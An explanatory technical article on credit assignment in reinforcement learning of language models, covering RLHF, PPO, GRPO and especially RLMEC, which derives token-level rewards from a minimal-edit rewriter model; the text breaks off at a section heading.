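# Token-level rewards from generative reward models in reinforcement learning of language models

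## Why one score for a whole answer is a weak training signal

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer, a scoring procedure grades it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make well-graded answers more likely. In most systems the grade is one number for the whole answer. But language models write in tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one, and an answer to a hard mathematics problem can contain tens of thousands of them. A single number does not identify which tokens made the answer succeed or fail. Token-level rewards are an attempt to do this by giving each token its own number, and a growing family of methods gets these numbers from a second language model, called a generative reward model.

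### Writing as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to text. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far (the prefix), and the action is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token appended, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. The model is the policy, a rule that gives every possible next token a probability. A complete response sampled from the policy is a rollout. Its reward is usually zero at every token except the last, which receives the score for the whole response.

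Suppose a policy must work out how many pens still write when three boxes hold 12 pens each and 5 of the pens are dry. It has written "3 × 12 = 36. 36" and now gives the minus sign a probability of 80% and the plus sign 20%. If it makes no other mistakes, whether its final answer is correct depends only on which sign it picks.

Reinforcement learning defines exactly how much such a choice is worth. The value of a prefix is the average final reward when the policy continues from it. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value is the chance of success, here 0.8. The advantage of a token is the value after it minus the value before it: +0.2 for the minus sign, −0.8 for the plus sign, and zero for every other token in this idealised solution. The value after the last token is the actual reward, so the advantages along a rollout always add up to that reward minus the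 value of the prompt alone. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much of this fixed total each token deserves. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, counts 56 methods from January 2024 to July 2026 whose main contribution is a new way of assigning credit for language models.

Nobody knows the true values, of course. Training algorithms have to estimate them from rollouts and scores.

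### From human preferences to one number

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the standard method with InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. It then trained a reward model to reproduce these preferences.

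The training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it step by step. The assumption is that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden strength $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected one $y_r$ depends only on the difference:

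$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the reward model gives both responses the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the preferred response 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores. The contractors compared whole responses, so their data does not identify which passage made one response better.

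The single score is also noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and its reward models predicted the preferences of contractors whose labels they had not been trained on with 69.6% accuracy. A better reward model helps, but unevenly. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), replacing a reward model of 13 billion parameters with one of 70 billion raised the trained policy's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 53% to 58%, but raised its average across all evaluations only from 62.2 to 62.8.

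With the reward model in place, the policy answers fresh prompts and gets one score per response. Left to chase that score freely, it can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. RLHF therefore keeps a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and charges the policy for departing from it. In the per-token form that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives, the reward at token $t$ is

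$$r_t = r_\varphi(x, y_{\le t})-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the charge. Its average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, hence the name KL penalty. The first term, from the reward model $r_\varphi$, is usually present only at the last token. So standard RLHF does attach a number to every token, but for all tokens except the last that number measures distance from the old model and carries no judgement of quality.

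### How the number reaches the tokens

Reinforcement learning of language models generally uses policy-gradient algorithms. For each token in a rollout, these algorithms all compute the change in the model's parameters that would make the token more likely after its prefix, then multiply that change by an estimate of the advantage. The update raises the token's probability if the estimate is positive and lowers it if the estimate is negative.

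The simplest estimate of a token's credit is the reward of the whole rollout. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces most later algorithms to two problems with this estimate: it varies widely from one rollout to the next, and it gives every token the same credit regardless of what the token contributed. Subtracting a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward, reduces the variance. It leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the token being evaluated.

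Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT, usually learns its baseline with a value model that is typically about as large as the policy. At every prefix, the value model predicts how much reward is still to come, and PPO computes each token's advantage from the changes in this prediction. PPO also clips the update, so that once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction its advantage favours, it isn't pushed any further.

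PPO with an accurate value model already assigns credit token by token, even when the only reward is one score for the whole answer. In the pen problem, the value model's prediction would fall from 0.8 to 0 at the plus sign, so PPO would penalize that token. But an accurate value model is hard to train, because it has to learn the value of every prefix from scores that arrive only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* gives this difficulty and the memory needed for a second large model as reasons to drop the value model.

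Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the same work introduced, drops it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of rollouts, 64 of them in the original experiments. If rollout $i$ gets reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

and in the outcome-only version every token of the rollout receives this same number. The KL penalty moves out of the reward and into the loss. With two rollouts, one right and one wrong, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If all rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing except its KL penalty.

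The scheme works, even though it looks crude. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model reached 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. Training on outcomes alone later produced the long chains of reasoning in DeepSeek-R1. Zhang calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter rollouts, but many rollouts are now long. A GSM8K-level problem takes about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged around 23,000 on a 2025 competition paper, and agents in one software-engineering setup used some 131,000 over 64 turns. When a run that long fails, one bad early command gets the same penalty as the dozens of sound ones after it.

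### Kinds of reward model

The InstructGPT reward model is discriminative. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines a discriminative reward model as a language model with an added output layer that produces a score, trained to tell good responses from bad. How finely a reward model scores a response is a separate choice from the type of output it produces, so a discriminative model can give more than one score per response. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which estimate at every token whether the final answer will be correct, and process reward models, which grade each step of the reasoning.

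A generative reward model keeps the original output of a language model, a probability for each possible next token. Rewards for individual tokens can come out of it by three routes:

- The model reads the policy's response, and the probability it gives to each token there becomes that token's score.
- The model writes something, such as a critique, a verdict or a corrected answer, and a program converts this text into scores for the tokens it concerns.
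- A program compares the probabilities that two models, or one model in two contexts, give to the same token, and uses the logarithm of their ratio.

The term "generative reward model" has no settled meaning. Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" as another name for using a language model as a judge, usually by instructing it to compare two answers and write a verdict. Pan and colleagues use a broader definition that includes both models that score by probability and models that write critiques, but they classify log-ratio rewards separately, under reward shaping. They also hold that generative models handle unfamiliar data better than discriminative ones. Lambert is less favourable, reporting that language-model judges tend to score below ordinary reward models on benchmarks. The two assessments concern different tests, so both could be right.

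### Two objections to scoring the whole answer

*Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents RLMEC, one of the early proposals to take token rewards from a generative model. RLMEC trains a reward model to correct wrong solutions with few changes, then uses that model's probabilities as the rewards. The motivation is that, in reasoning tasks, a policy's right and wrong solutions to the same problem tend to differ in only a few decisive words or steps.

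Chen and colleagues raise two objections to giving a whole answer one score. First, most tokens in an answer are unimportant, so most of the training signal falls on them and little on the decisive ones. Second, when a right and a wrong answer share text, the algorithm raises the probability of that text because of the right answer and lowers it because of the wrong one, which they call an "optimization conflict".

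The first objection is sound, but counting tokens exaggerates it. The gradient on the chosen token's logit is proportional to the advantage times one minus the token's probability. That second factor is 0.01 for a token at 99% and 0.8 for the plus sign at 20%. Much of the unimportant text in a solution is nearly certain (the end of a word, the right-hand side of an easy sum), so a uniform advantage changes it little. But where the policy splits its probability between harmless alternatives, such as "so" and "therefore", the chosen token gets a large update in a direction unrelated to its merit.

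The second objection can be checked on the pen problem. Let one rollout be "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 5 = 31" with advantage +1, and the other "3 × 12 = 36. 36 + 5 = 41" with advantage −1. Up to the second "36" both contain the same tokens after the same prefixes, so the parameter change that would make each token more likely is identical in the two. For a shared token $y_t$ the total push is

$$(+1)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+(-1)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=0.$$

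The opposite pushes cancel on the opening tokens that the two solutions share. The solutions first differ at the sign, so that is where training first has a net effect, making the minus sign more likely and the plus sign less likely. Comparing the rollouts locates the mistake without a label showing where it is.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove the general version. For all the rollouts in a group that agree up to and including a given token, replacing their separate advantages at that token with one computed from their average reward leaves the GRPO objective unchanged. As in the example, identical tokens after identical prefixes have identical probabilities, so only the sum of their advantages matters. Outcome-only GRPO is thus equivalent to training with step-level rewards, where a step is a stretch of text that some set of rollouts shares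 and its reward is the average outcome of those rollouts. That average is a rough estimate of the prefix's value, which PPO's value model is trained to predict.

The proof requires that all tokens in the group carry equal weight in the loss and that each batch of rollouts is used for only one update. The original GRPO doesn't meet the first condition because it divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If the right solution has 100 tokens and the wrong one 200, a shared token receives +1/100 and −1/200, so the opening gets a net upward push only because the wrong solution was longer. Equal weighting has since become common practice, and *PrAg-PO* (2026) lists three widely used training libraries that have it. The second condition matters because clipping can take effect in later updates and remove the upward push on a shared token while leaving the downward push.

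The theorem doesn't cover words that two answers share after they diverge. Both pen solutions might end with "pens still write", but the text before those words differs, so the two training updates to their probabilities cancel only to the extent that the network processes the two contexts alike. The objection of Chen and colleagues still partly applies to this later overlap.

### How much credit the averaging assigns

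The theorem would matter little in practice if rollouts rarely began with the same tokens. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and checked each group for rollouts that shared a longer prefix than the group as a whole. With six rollouts per group, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had such rollouts; with 36 per group, all 1,100 did. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because one extra shared token between two rollouts is enough for a group to count. A better measure is the share of a rollout's tokens that lie in a common prefix, which rose steeply during training as the policy's answers became more alike. Shared prefixes therefore help least early in training, when the policy has most to learn. After the last shared token, every token still gets only its own rollout's score, and in a response of 20,000 tokens, nearly all the tokens are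 likely to come after that point.

Sullivan and Koller also point out that, as a side effect, training can make the best solution in a group harder to reach again. Suppose six rollouts earn 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. Those three average 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so the opening gets an advantage of −0.22 three times, once for each rollout that contains it. The negative estimate is reasonable, because the policy does worse on average from that opening, but it also discourages the opening that led to the best solution. To reduce this effect, λ-GRPO divides each token's term in the loss by the number of rollouts that share the token. On five mathematics benchmarks, it raised the average accuracy of a Qwen-based model from 48.4% to 55.8% without a KL penalty and from 53.9% to 57.4% with one. A small Llama model improved slightly without the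 penalty and not at all with it. Even with this change, the final score is the only source of information.

On average, a single score for the whole answer pushes each token in the right direction. The mean reward over all rollouts that pass through a given token is by definition the value after that token, so the average push on the token reflects its true advantage, apart from the distortions of normalisation and clipping. The weakness is that the average can need many rollouts. In the pen problem, one rollout with the plus sign and one without it are enough to expose the mistake. But if a choice of phrasing raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%, and each rollout returns only a 0 or a 1, it takes about 5,000 rollouts through each alternative for the difference to reach two standard errors. Real training is somewhat less wasteful, because what the policy learns on one problem carries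 over to others, but with 6 or 64 rollouts per prompt, most small contributions are undetectable in any one update.

A score from another model can avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on averaging over many rollouts. But while the noise in outcome rewards shrinks as rollouts accumulate, a reward model that wrongly marks down a harmless token will keep marking it down in later rollouts.

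## Training a reward model to correct wrong answers with few changes

A model that scores individual tokens needs training data with token-level labels, which comparisons of whole answers don't provide. RLMEC gets these labels from corrections. If a corrector changes a wrong solution only where necessary, the words it replaces are probably wrong and the rest are probably correct. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teacher who fixes the mistakes in a student's homework without writing out a new solution. They train their reward model, the rewriter, to correct solutions in the same way.

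### From wrong rollouts to training data

Chen and colleagues first collect wrong solutions by having the policy answer the training problems. For question answering, the policy is LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta, which they had already fine-tuned on about 15,700 multiple-choice questions with worked explanations. For mathematics, it is MAmmoTH, a model already tuned on mathematical solutions. Both come in versions with 7 billion (7B) and 13 billion (13B) parameters.

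A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude 2, then acts as the teacher and does two tasks on these wrong solutions.

| Subtask | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Error locating | problem, reference solution, wrong rollout | number of the first wrong step |
| Solution rewriting | problem, reference solution, wrong rollout, first wrong step | corrected solution |

A program splits the text into steps at full stops and question marks, so each step is a sentence. In the paper's example, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The rollout correctly computes 48/2 = 24 for May, but then halves that number and gives 12 for April. The teacher identifies this second step as the first error, and the rewrite changes April's number back to 48. The teacher has to find the first error because later steps build on it and are often wrong only for that reason.

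Each prompt to Claude 2 includes a few hand-made examples. The rewriting examples change only a handful of tokens, and the instruction specifies "minimal modifications".

Chen and colleagues then take a copy of the policy's starting model and fine-tune it on Claude 2's answers to both subtasks, mixed into one data set. The loss counts only the output. For a problem $x$ with reference solution $s$, wrong rollout $\hat y$ and corrected solution $\tilde y$, the rewriting loss is

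$$L(\varphi)=-\sum_j \log P_\varphi(\tilde y_j\mid p_R, x, s, \hat y, \tilde y_{<j}),$$

where $p_R$ is the rewriting instruction and $\varphi$ the rewriter's parameters. Most of $\tilde y$ is identical to $\hat y$, so the rewriter mainly learns to copy, and to depart from the original at a few places. This kind of training is called distillation. RLMEC needs it for more than economy: the rewards require a probability for every token of a given text, and a hosted model like Claude 2 returns only what it writes.

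It is unclear whether the rewriter receives the first wrong step as an input. The paper's equation for rewriting includes it, as does the table above, but the printed prompt and the formula that later produces the rewards do not. If the prompt is accurate, error locating helps the rewriter only as a second training task, and the rewriter isn't given the error's location when it scores a rollout.

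### The reference solution is always in the input

The rewriter, unlike the policy, receives the reference solution, both when it learns to correct wrong answers and when it scores the policy's rollouts. This restricts RLMEC to problems with a known worked solution, but it makes the rewriter's task much easier, because comparing two solutions takes less skill than solving the problem.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, measured how much the reference solution helps in a related method with no separate teacher. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters compared its own wrong rollout with the reference solution, identified the first wrong step and rewrote only that step. It then continued from the rewritten step without the reference solution. The test used 334 competition problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, with 32 continuations for each.

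| Starting point of the continuation | Problems solved at least once | Correct continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Original wrong step | 29 of 334 | 0.0713% |
| Replacement written without the reference solution | 47 of 334 | 0.171% |
| Replacement written with the reference solution | 80 of 334 | 1.56% |

Starting again from the problem alone solved 40. Without the reference solution, the model's corrections were barely more useful than a fresh attempt, and with it the success rate was nine times higher. These problems are very hard for a small model, and the gap would probably be narrower on grade-school arithmetic.

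### Counting the edits

The usual measure of how far two texts differ is the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Here the units are tokens. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ tokens of text $a$ and the first $j$ tokens of text $b$. Then $D(i,0)=i$, $D(0,j)=j$, and

$$D(i,j)=\min\{D(i-1,j)+1,\; D(i,j-1)+1,\; D(i-1,j-1)+c_{ij}\},$$

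with $c_{ij}=0$ if $a_i=b_j$ and 1 otherwise. The first option deletes a token of $a$, the second inserts a token of $b$, and the third keeps a token or substitutes another for it. A program fills in the table of values from the shortest beginnings upward, then traces the cheapest path back to find which tokens changed.

Take a problem that will serve for the next few sections. A baker has 12 loaves, sells 5 and bakes 8 more; how many loaves are there now? The policy writes

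"12 - 5 = 8. 8 + 8 = 16."

and the rewriter corrects this to

"12 - 5 = 7. 7 + 8 = 15."

If each number, sign and full stop is one token, each solution has 12 tokens and the edit distance between them is 3. Two 8s change to 7s, and the 16 changes to 15. Fewer edits would not be enough, because neither 7 nor 15 occurs in the original, so each of the three new tokens needs its own edit.

Only the first substitution corrects a mistake by the policy. The 8 that opens the second sentence is copied correctly from the result before it, and 8 + 8 is 16. In terms of the advantage, the policy's chance of success drops to about zero at the first wrong 8, and the two later tokens do not lower it further. The correction has to change them anyway because they depend on the first. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect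 in a program that the paper's model had repaired. The policy's loss on the repaired version was close to zero up to the first change, then rose sharply and stayed high to the end. The paper attributes this to each token's dependence on all the earlier ones. So even a perfect correction with the fewest possible edits can mark three tokens when only one was a mistake.

The rewrite with the fewest edits may not correct the original mistake. For example, changing only the 16 to 15 gives the right final answer but leaves "12 - 5 = 8" uncorrected. The rewriting prompt includes instructions to correct the mistakes, reach the correct answer and change as little as possible, and the last two alone would favour this shortcut. The hand-made examples and the practice in locating the first error presumably make it less likely. Yang and colleagues faced a similar risk and discarded any replacement step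 that contained the final answer.

The rewriter learns to make few edits from the corrections it is trained to reproduce, so the minimum editing constraint holds only as well as Claude 2 followed its instructions when writing them. The rewriter's loss has no term for the constraint. Chen and colleagues use the Levenshtein algorithm only later, to decide which tokens of a corrected solution the policy's training should emphasize most.

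### Why a free rewrite would not do

Suppose the rewriter answered the baker problem with "The baker sells 5 of the 12 loaves, which leaves 7, and then bakes 8 more, making 15." This solution is correct, but nearly every token differs from the policy's, including those in the policy's correct step "12 - 5", so a differing token would show only that the wording had changed.

Comparing the rollout with the reference solution has the same defect. In one of the paper's examples, which asks for the missing number in a series, the rollout's reasoning is correct but its answer is B, while the reference solution has C. The rollout also opens with "Let's think about the multi-choice question step by step", while the reference solution leaves out "step by step". A direct comparison would flag those three harmless words along with the wrong letter, whereas a minimal correction changes only the letter.

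Language models do drift in this way when nothing restrains them. *RefineX* (2025) addresses a different task, cleaning up text for pre-training, but found in its case studies that free end-to-end rewriting altered style and vocabulary, whereas a method limited to deletions left the remaining text unchanged, including its imperfections.

A light edit also stays close to text that the policy might have written. Yang and colleagues compared how probable several kinds of training text were under the base model. Rollouts with one replaced step were the most probable, ahead of complete rewrites by the same model, and human-written reference solutions were among the least probable. This is partly by construction, because everything before the replaced step is the model's own output. Keeping those earlier steps is also the attraction of the approach, especially on long solutions. In the rollouts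 that Yang and colleagues examined, more than 60% of first errors came after the fiftieth step, so a full rewrite would discard much sound reasoning.

### How good are the corrections?

Chen and colleagues compared the rewriter with its teacher, Claude 2, on the question-answering tasks. They measured how far each model's corrections were from the original rollouts and how often the corrected solutions were right. Both models' corrections were much closer to the rollouts than the reference solutions were. The rewriter made slightly fewer edits than Claude 2 and was about as accurate. Chen and colleagues conclude that smaller models can learn the rewriting task easily.

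For mathematics, the evidence is indirect. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned policies on corrected solutions alone, either Claude 2's or the rewriter's. The two sets were nearly interchangeable as training data, with the policies' average accuracy differing by at most half a percentage point across both policy sizes and both kinds of task.

It is not very surprising that a 7B model can keep up with Claude 2 here, because most of the output is copied and the input includes the right answer. For the same reason, accuracy and edit distance are weak tests of whether the rewriter changes the right tokens, which is what RLMEC needs. The shortcut that turns 16 into 15 would score perfectly on accuracy and better than the proper correction on edit distance. Yang and colleagues' test comes closer to testing whether the right tokens change, because a replacement step raises the policy's success rate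 only if it fixes an error that mattered.

Corrections without a reference solution are much less dependable. Ma and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original policy as the corrector, with no training for the task. For programming problems, its prompt contained the question, the policy's program, the program's score, and an instruction to repeat correct code unchanged and repair the rest. Some repairs scored worse than the original, and this became more common as the policy got better and its programs became harder to improve. Ma and colleagues therefore discarded every repair that didn't raise the score. Late in training, fewer than 10% of rollouts had a repair that raised it. This kind of filter takes little compute wherever a program can check the answer, but it too would accept the 15.

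### Should the rewriter match the policy in size?

Chen and colleagues tried both sizes of rewriter with both sizes of policy, which tests whether a larger rewriter gives better rewards. The figures are the trained policy's average accuracy, in percent, over four test sets for each kind of task.

| | 7B policy, question answering | 7B policy, mathematics | 13B policy, question answering | 13B policy, mathematics |
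|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B rewriter | 62.12 | 38.23 | 66.40 | 43.74 |
| 13B rewriter | 61.32 | 37.46 | 68.61 | 44.31 |

The rewriter of the same size as the policy did better in every column of the table. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because two models with the same starting point give similar probabilities to the same text, which makes the rewriter's signals more suitable for the policy. The table doesn't support a much stronger claim.

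The two columns for the 13B policy can't show whether a similar rewriter or a bigger one is better, because the matching rewriter is also the bigger one. This includes the one large difference, 2.21 points on question answering. Only the 7B policy separates the two explanations, and its gaps are 0.80 and 0.77 points. With test sets of this size, the choice of questions gives each average a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, before counting any variation between training runs. The gaps are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, since both policies answered the same questions, but a repeat of the experiment could easily reverse them.

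The explanation also does not fit well with the purpose of the training. A rewriter that had fully learned to copy whatever is correct would give correct tokens a high probability even if it would have worded them differently, so its resemblance to the policy would hardly matter. If resemblance does matter, the likely reason is that the copying is imperfect and the scores partly reflect how the rewriter would have worded the answer itself. The training data could also explain the result. If each rewriter was trained on the mistakes of the policy of its own size, the 13B rewriter had less training on the mistakes of a 7B policy, regardless of the two models' distributions. A cleaner experiment would hold the size fixed and vary the starting model.

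In Yang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a larger model wrote better corrections. When a 30-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family wrote the replacement steps for the 4-billion-parameter policy, the policy solved 101 of the 334 problems, against 80 with its own replacements, and the share of correct continuations rose from 1.56% to 2.87%. But these experiments tested written corrections, whereas the rewards in RLMEC come from probabilities. A stronger model may well write better corrections and still give less suitable probabilities for another model's text. The safest conclusion from the present evidence, which Chen and colleagues also draw, is that using a smaller rewriter sacrifices little performance. With the 7B rewriter, the 13B policy still improved on its starting accuracy of 64.70% in question answering and 41.04% in mathematics.

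### Solutions that take another route

A problem can have several valid solutions, but the rewriter's input includes only one. Suppose the reference solution for the baker problem adds first: "12 + 8 = 20. 20 - 5 = 15." The policy's attempt subtracts first, which is equally valid, but makes one error. Correcting that error still takes three substitutions. Converting the attempt into the reference solution takes seven, one of which replaces the first minus sign, even though it was correct. A rewriter that favors the reference solution would therefore penalize correct tokens for belonging to a different method.

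The error-locating prompt guards against this because it contains a sentence saying that the method in the rollout may differ from the reference solution and still be correct. The rewriting prompt, which RLMEC uses to compute rewards, has no such sentence. The request for minimal modifications also offers some protection, since switching to the reference method usually takes more edits than fixing the error. That protection is weakest when the policy's plan is itself unsound, because a small repair may not exist and the rewriter may then have to use the reference solution.

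Chen and colleagues show one case in which the trained policy reached the reference answer by different reasoning. The question is what emotion applying for a job can cause, even in someone who gets it. The reference solution bases its answer, stress, on the uncertainty of the outcome. After training, the policy gave the same answer but based it directly on the wording of the question and didn't mention uncertainty. A single chosen example can't establish how often this happens. To find out, one could take correct rollouts that use a different method from the reference solution and check whether the rewriter leaves them unchanged.

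## From the rewriter's probabilities to token rewards and policy updates

RLMEC scores all of a rollout's tokens in one pass through the rewriter, without generating a correction. It gives the rewriter its usual input (the instruction, the problem, the reference solution and the rollout), followed by a second copy of the rollout where the correction would normally go. At each position, it records the probability that the rewriter assigns to the policy's own token. Because the rewriter learned mostly to copy, this is roughly the chance that it would keep the token, given that it has kept every token before it.

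### The reward formula

Chen and colleagues turn the probability of token $\hat y_t$ into a reward by subtracting 0.5 and clipping the result:

$$R_t=\operatorname{clip}\big(P_\varphi(\hat y_t\mid p_R,x,s,\hat y,\hat y_{<t})-0.5,\ \alpha,\ \beta\big).$$

Clipping replaces any value below $\alpha$ with $\alpha$ and any value above $\beta$ with $\beta$. For negative samples, $\alpha = -0.1$ and $\beta = 0$, and for positive samples, $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

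The value 0.5 is the midpoint of the probability's possible range, though the paper calls it the median. The median over actual tokens would be close to 1 for a model that mostly copies. The threshold makes sense because above 0.5 the rewriter is more likely to keep the token than to change it. The 0.5 matters because it determines which tokens the clipping sets to zero. Without clipping, subtracting the same constant from every token's reward would only add a baseline, which makes no difference on average.

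Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) never define positive and negative samples. When they compare RLMEC with ordinary fine-tuning, they use "negative samples" for failed attempts that fine-tuning discards, so a rollout is probably positive if its final answer is right and negative if it is wrong. A corrected solution from the rewriter could conceivably count as positive too. In the instructions released with their code, the rewriter corrects the samples before a script generates the token signals, which fits either interpretation.

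Here is the baker's wrong solution, "12 - 5 = 8. 8 + 8 = 16.", scored as a negative sample. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Token | Rewriter's probability | Minus 0.5 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| each of "12 - 5 =" | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 8, the result of the first sum | 0.02 | −0.48 | −0.1 |
| 8, copied into the second sum | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| each of "+ 8 =" | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 |
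| 16 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.1 |
| each full stop | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 |

For wrong rollouts, the upper limit of zero keeps correct tokens out of the update, so that training concentrates on the errors. For positive samples, the lower limit of zero means that a token to which the rewriter assigns a low probability gets no reward but also no penalty. This protects the policy from false alarms. The rewriter was trained only on wrong solutions, each of which needed a change, so it may well assign a low probability to a token or two in a solution that needs no correction.

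The outer limit of −0.1 takes effect at any probability below 0.4, so the first wrong 8 and the 16 get the same penalty even though the rewriter is far surer about the 8. Only probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5 give a smaller penalty, so the penalty is nearly all-or-nothing. A diagram in the published version of Chen and colleagues' paper fits this pattern, with rewards of −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0 for part of the wrong solution about Natalia's clips. The outer limit of 0.5 never takes effect, because a probability minus 0.5 can't exceed 0.5.

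Chen and colleagues don't explain why rewards can reach 0.5 but penalties only −0.1, but the arithmetic of the update suggests a reason. The push on the chosen token's logit is proportional to the reward times one minus the token's probability. Suppose that after "12 - 5 =" the policy gives 7 a probability of 80% and 8 a probability of 20%. With a reward of 0.45, a right rollout pushes the logit of 7 up by 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09. With the penalty limited to −0.1, a wrong rollout pushes the logit of 8 down by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The unequal ranges produce nearly equal pushes because a mistake is usually less probable than the token it displaces. With the full penalty of −0.48, the wrong rollout's push would be more than four times as strong as the right one's.

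A small penalty is also safer because a penalty doesn't show the model what to write instead. Lowering the probability of the token 8 mostly raises the probabilities of other tokens that were already likely, and on a hard problem those may also be wrong.

### What the final answer still contributes

If the final answer determines whether a sample is positive, RLMEC still uses the outcome reward, because the outcome determines the range of the token rewards and therefore their sign.

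A harmless token that the rewriter scores at 0.95, whatever happens later, earns 0.45 when the rollout ends in the right answer and 0 when it doesn't. Its average reward is therefore 0.45 times the chance of success after that token. Apart from the factor of 0.45, this reward has the same average and noise as the reward from outcome-only training. The rewriter adds a penalty for low-scoring tokens in failed rollouts and gives a smaller reward to lower-scoring tokens in successful ones.

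One of the two objections that Chen and colleagues raised to scoring whole answers was that most of the training signal falls on unimportant tokens. RLMEC removes that problem in failed rollouts but not in successful ones. In the successful rollout "12 - 5 = 7. 7 + 8 = 15.", nearly every token scores about 0.45, and the reward for the decisive 7 is no larger than the reward for the full stop after it.

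They also objected that right and wrong answers push the probability of their shared text in opposite directions. RLMEC prevents this by giving the shared text 0 in the wrong rollout and a positive reward in the right one. In GRPO, though, the opposite updates are useful because they cancel on the shared opening. Without a penalty to cancel the reward, each batch makes the policy more likely to repeat the openings of its right solutions, whether or not those openings helped. The rewards for equally good openings balance out only over many rollouts.

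Because the rewards depend on the final answer, mistakes also go unpenalized when they happen to lead to the right one. In "12 - 5 = 8. 8 + 8 = 15.", two errors cancel out. The solution counts as a positive sample, so none of its tokens can be penalized, not even the first 8.

### Scoring the tokens after the first error

Scores are easiest to interpret up to the first mistake. Before that point, the text in the output position is the same as in a good correction, so the rewriter is doing what it was trained to do. After the wrong 8, the output reads "12 - 5 = 8.", which is not how a good correction would begin.

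Given this prefix, an 8 correctly carries the previous result forward, but the reference solution has a 7. The rewriter's training doesn't determine which number it will favour, because the output in training always followed the corrected text. The rewriter learned to write 7 after "12 - 5 = 7.", but it had no examples of how to continue from an error that it had left in place. Its probability for the copied 8 therefore depends on how the network happens to generalise. The 0.45 in the table represents a rewriter that gives the two continuations similar probabilities, but 0.95 or 0.02 would be just as plausible.

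The copied 8 has an advantage of zero, and a rewriter that follows the prefix gives it a reward of zero. A rewriter that follows the reference gives it −0.1, which penalises the policy for carrying a result forward correctly, something every correct solution depends on. The copied 7 in correct rollouts earns a positive reward that counteracts this penalty, but this is the same kind of conflict that RLMEC was meant to remove.

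The problem affects operators as well as copied numbers. In one of the paper's examples, a waiter had 12 customers, lost 15 and got 14 new ones. The policy wrote "12-15=3" and then "14+3=17", but the answer should be 11. The first result should be −3, and the smallest correction to the second sum changes its plus sign to a minus, even though adding is sensible after "3 customers left".

The rewriter also learned to locate the first wrong step, so a program could fix this by setting every reward after that step to zero. RLMEC's formula keeps the later scores, which can be useful. If the baker solution had continued with "8 + 8 = 17", the 17 would be a new mistake. Its advantage would still be zero because the earlier mistake had already made the answer wrong, so even a perfect estimate of the advantage on this problem wouldn't teach the policy that 8 + 8 is not 17. A score for local correctness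 can teach this, which will help the policy on other problems.

The rewriter's probabilities can also penalize omissions. Suppose the policy stops too early and writes "12 - 5 = 7. The answer is 7." The correction has to insert "7 + 8 = 15." before "The", where there is no wrong token to replace. A good rewriter will still give "The" a low probability, because the missing sum should begin there. The penalty then falls on the token where the policy skipped the sum.

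### Correct words that the rewriter would not have chosen

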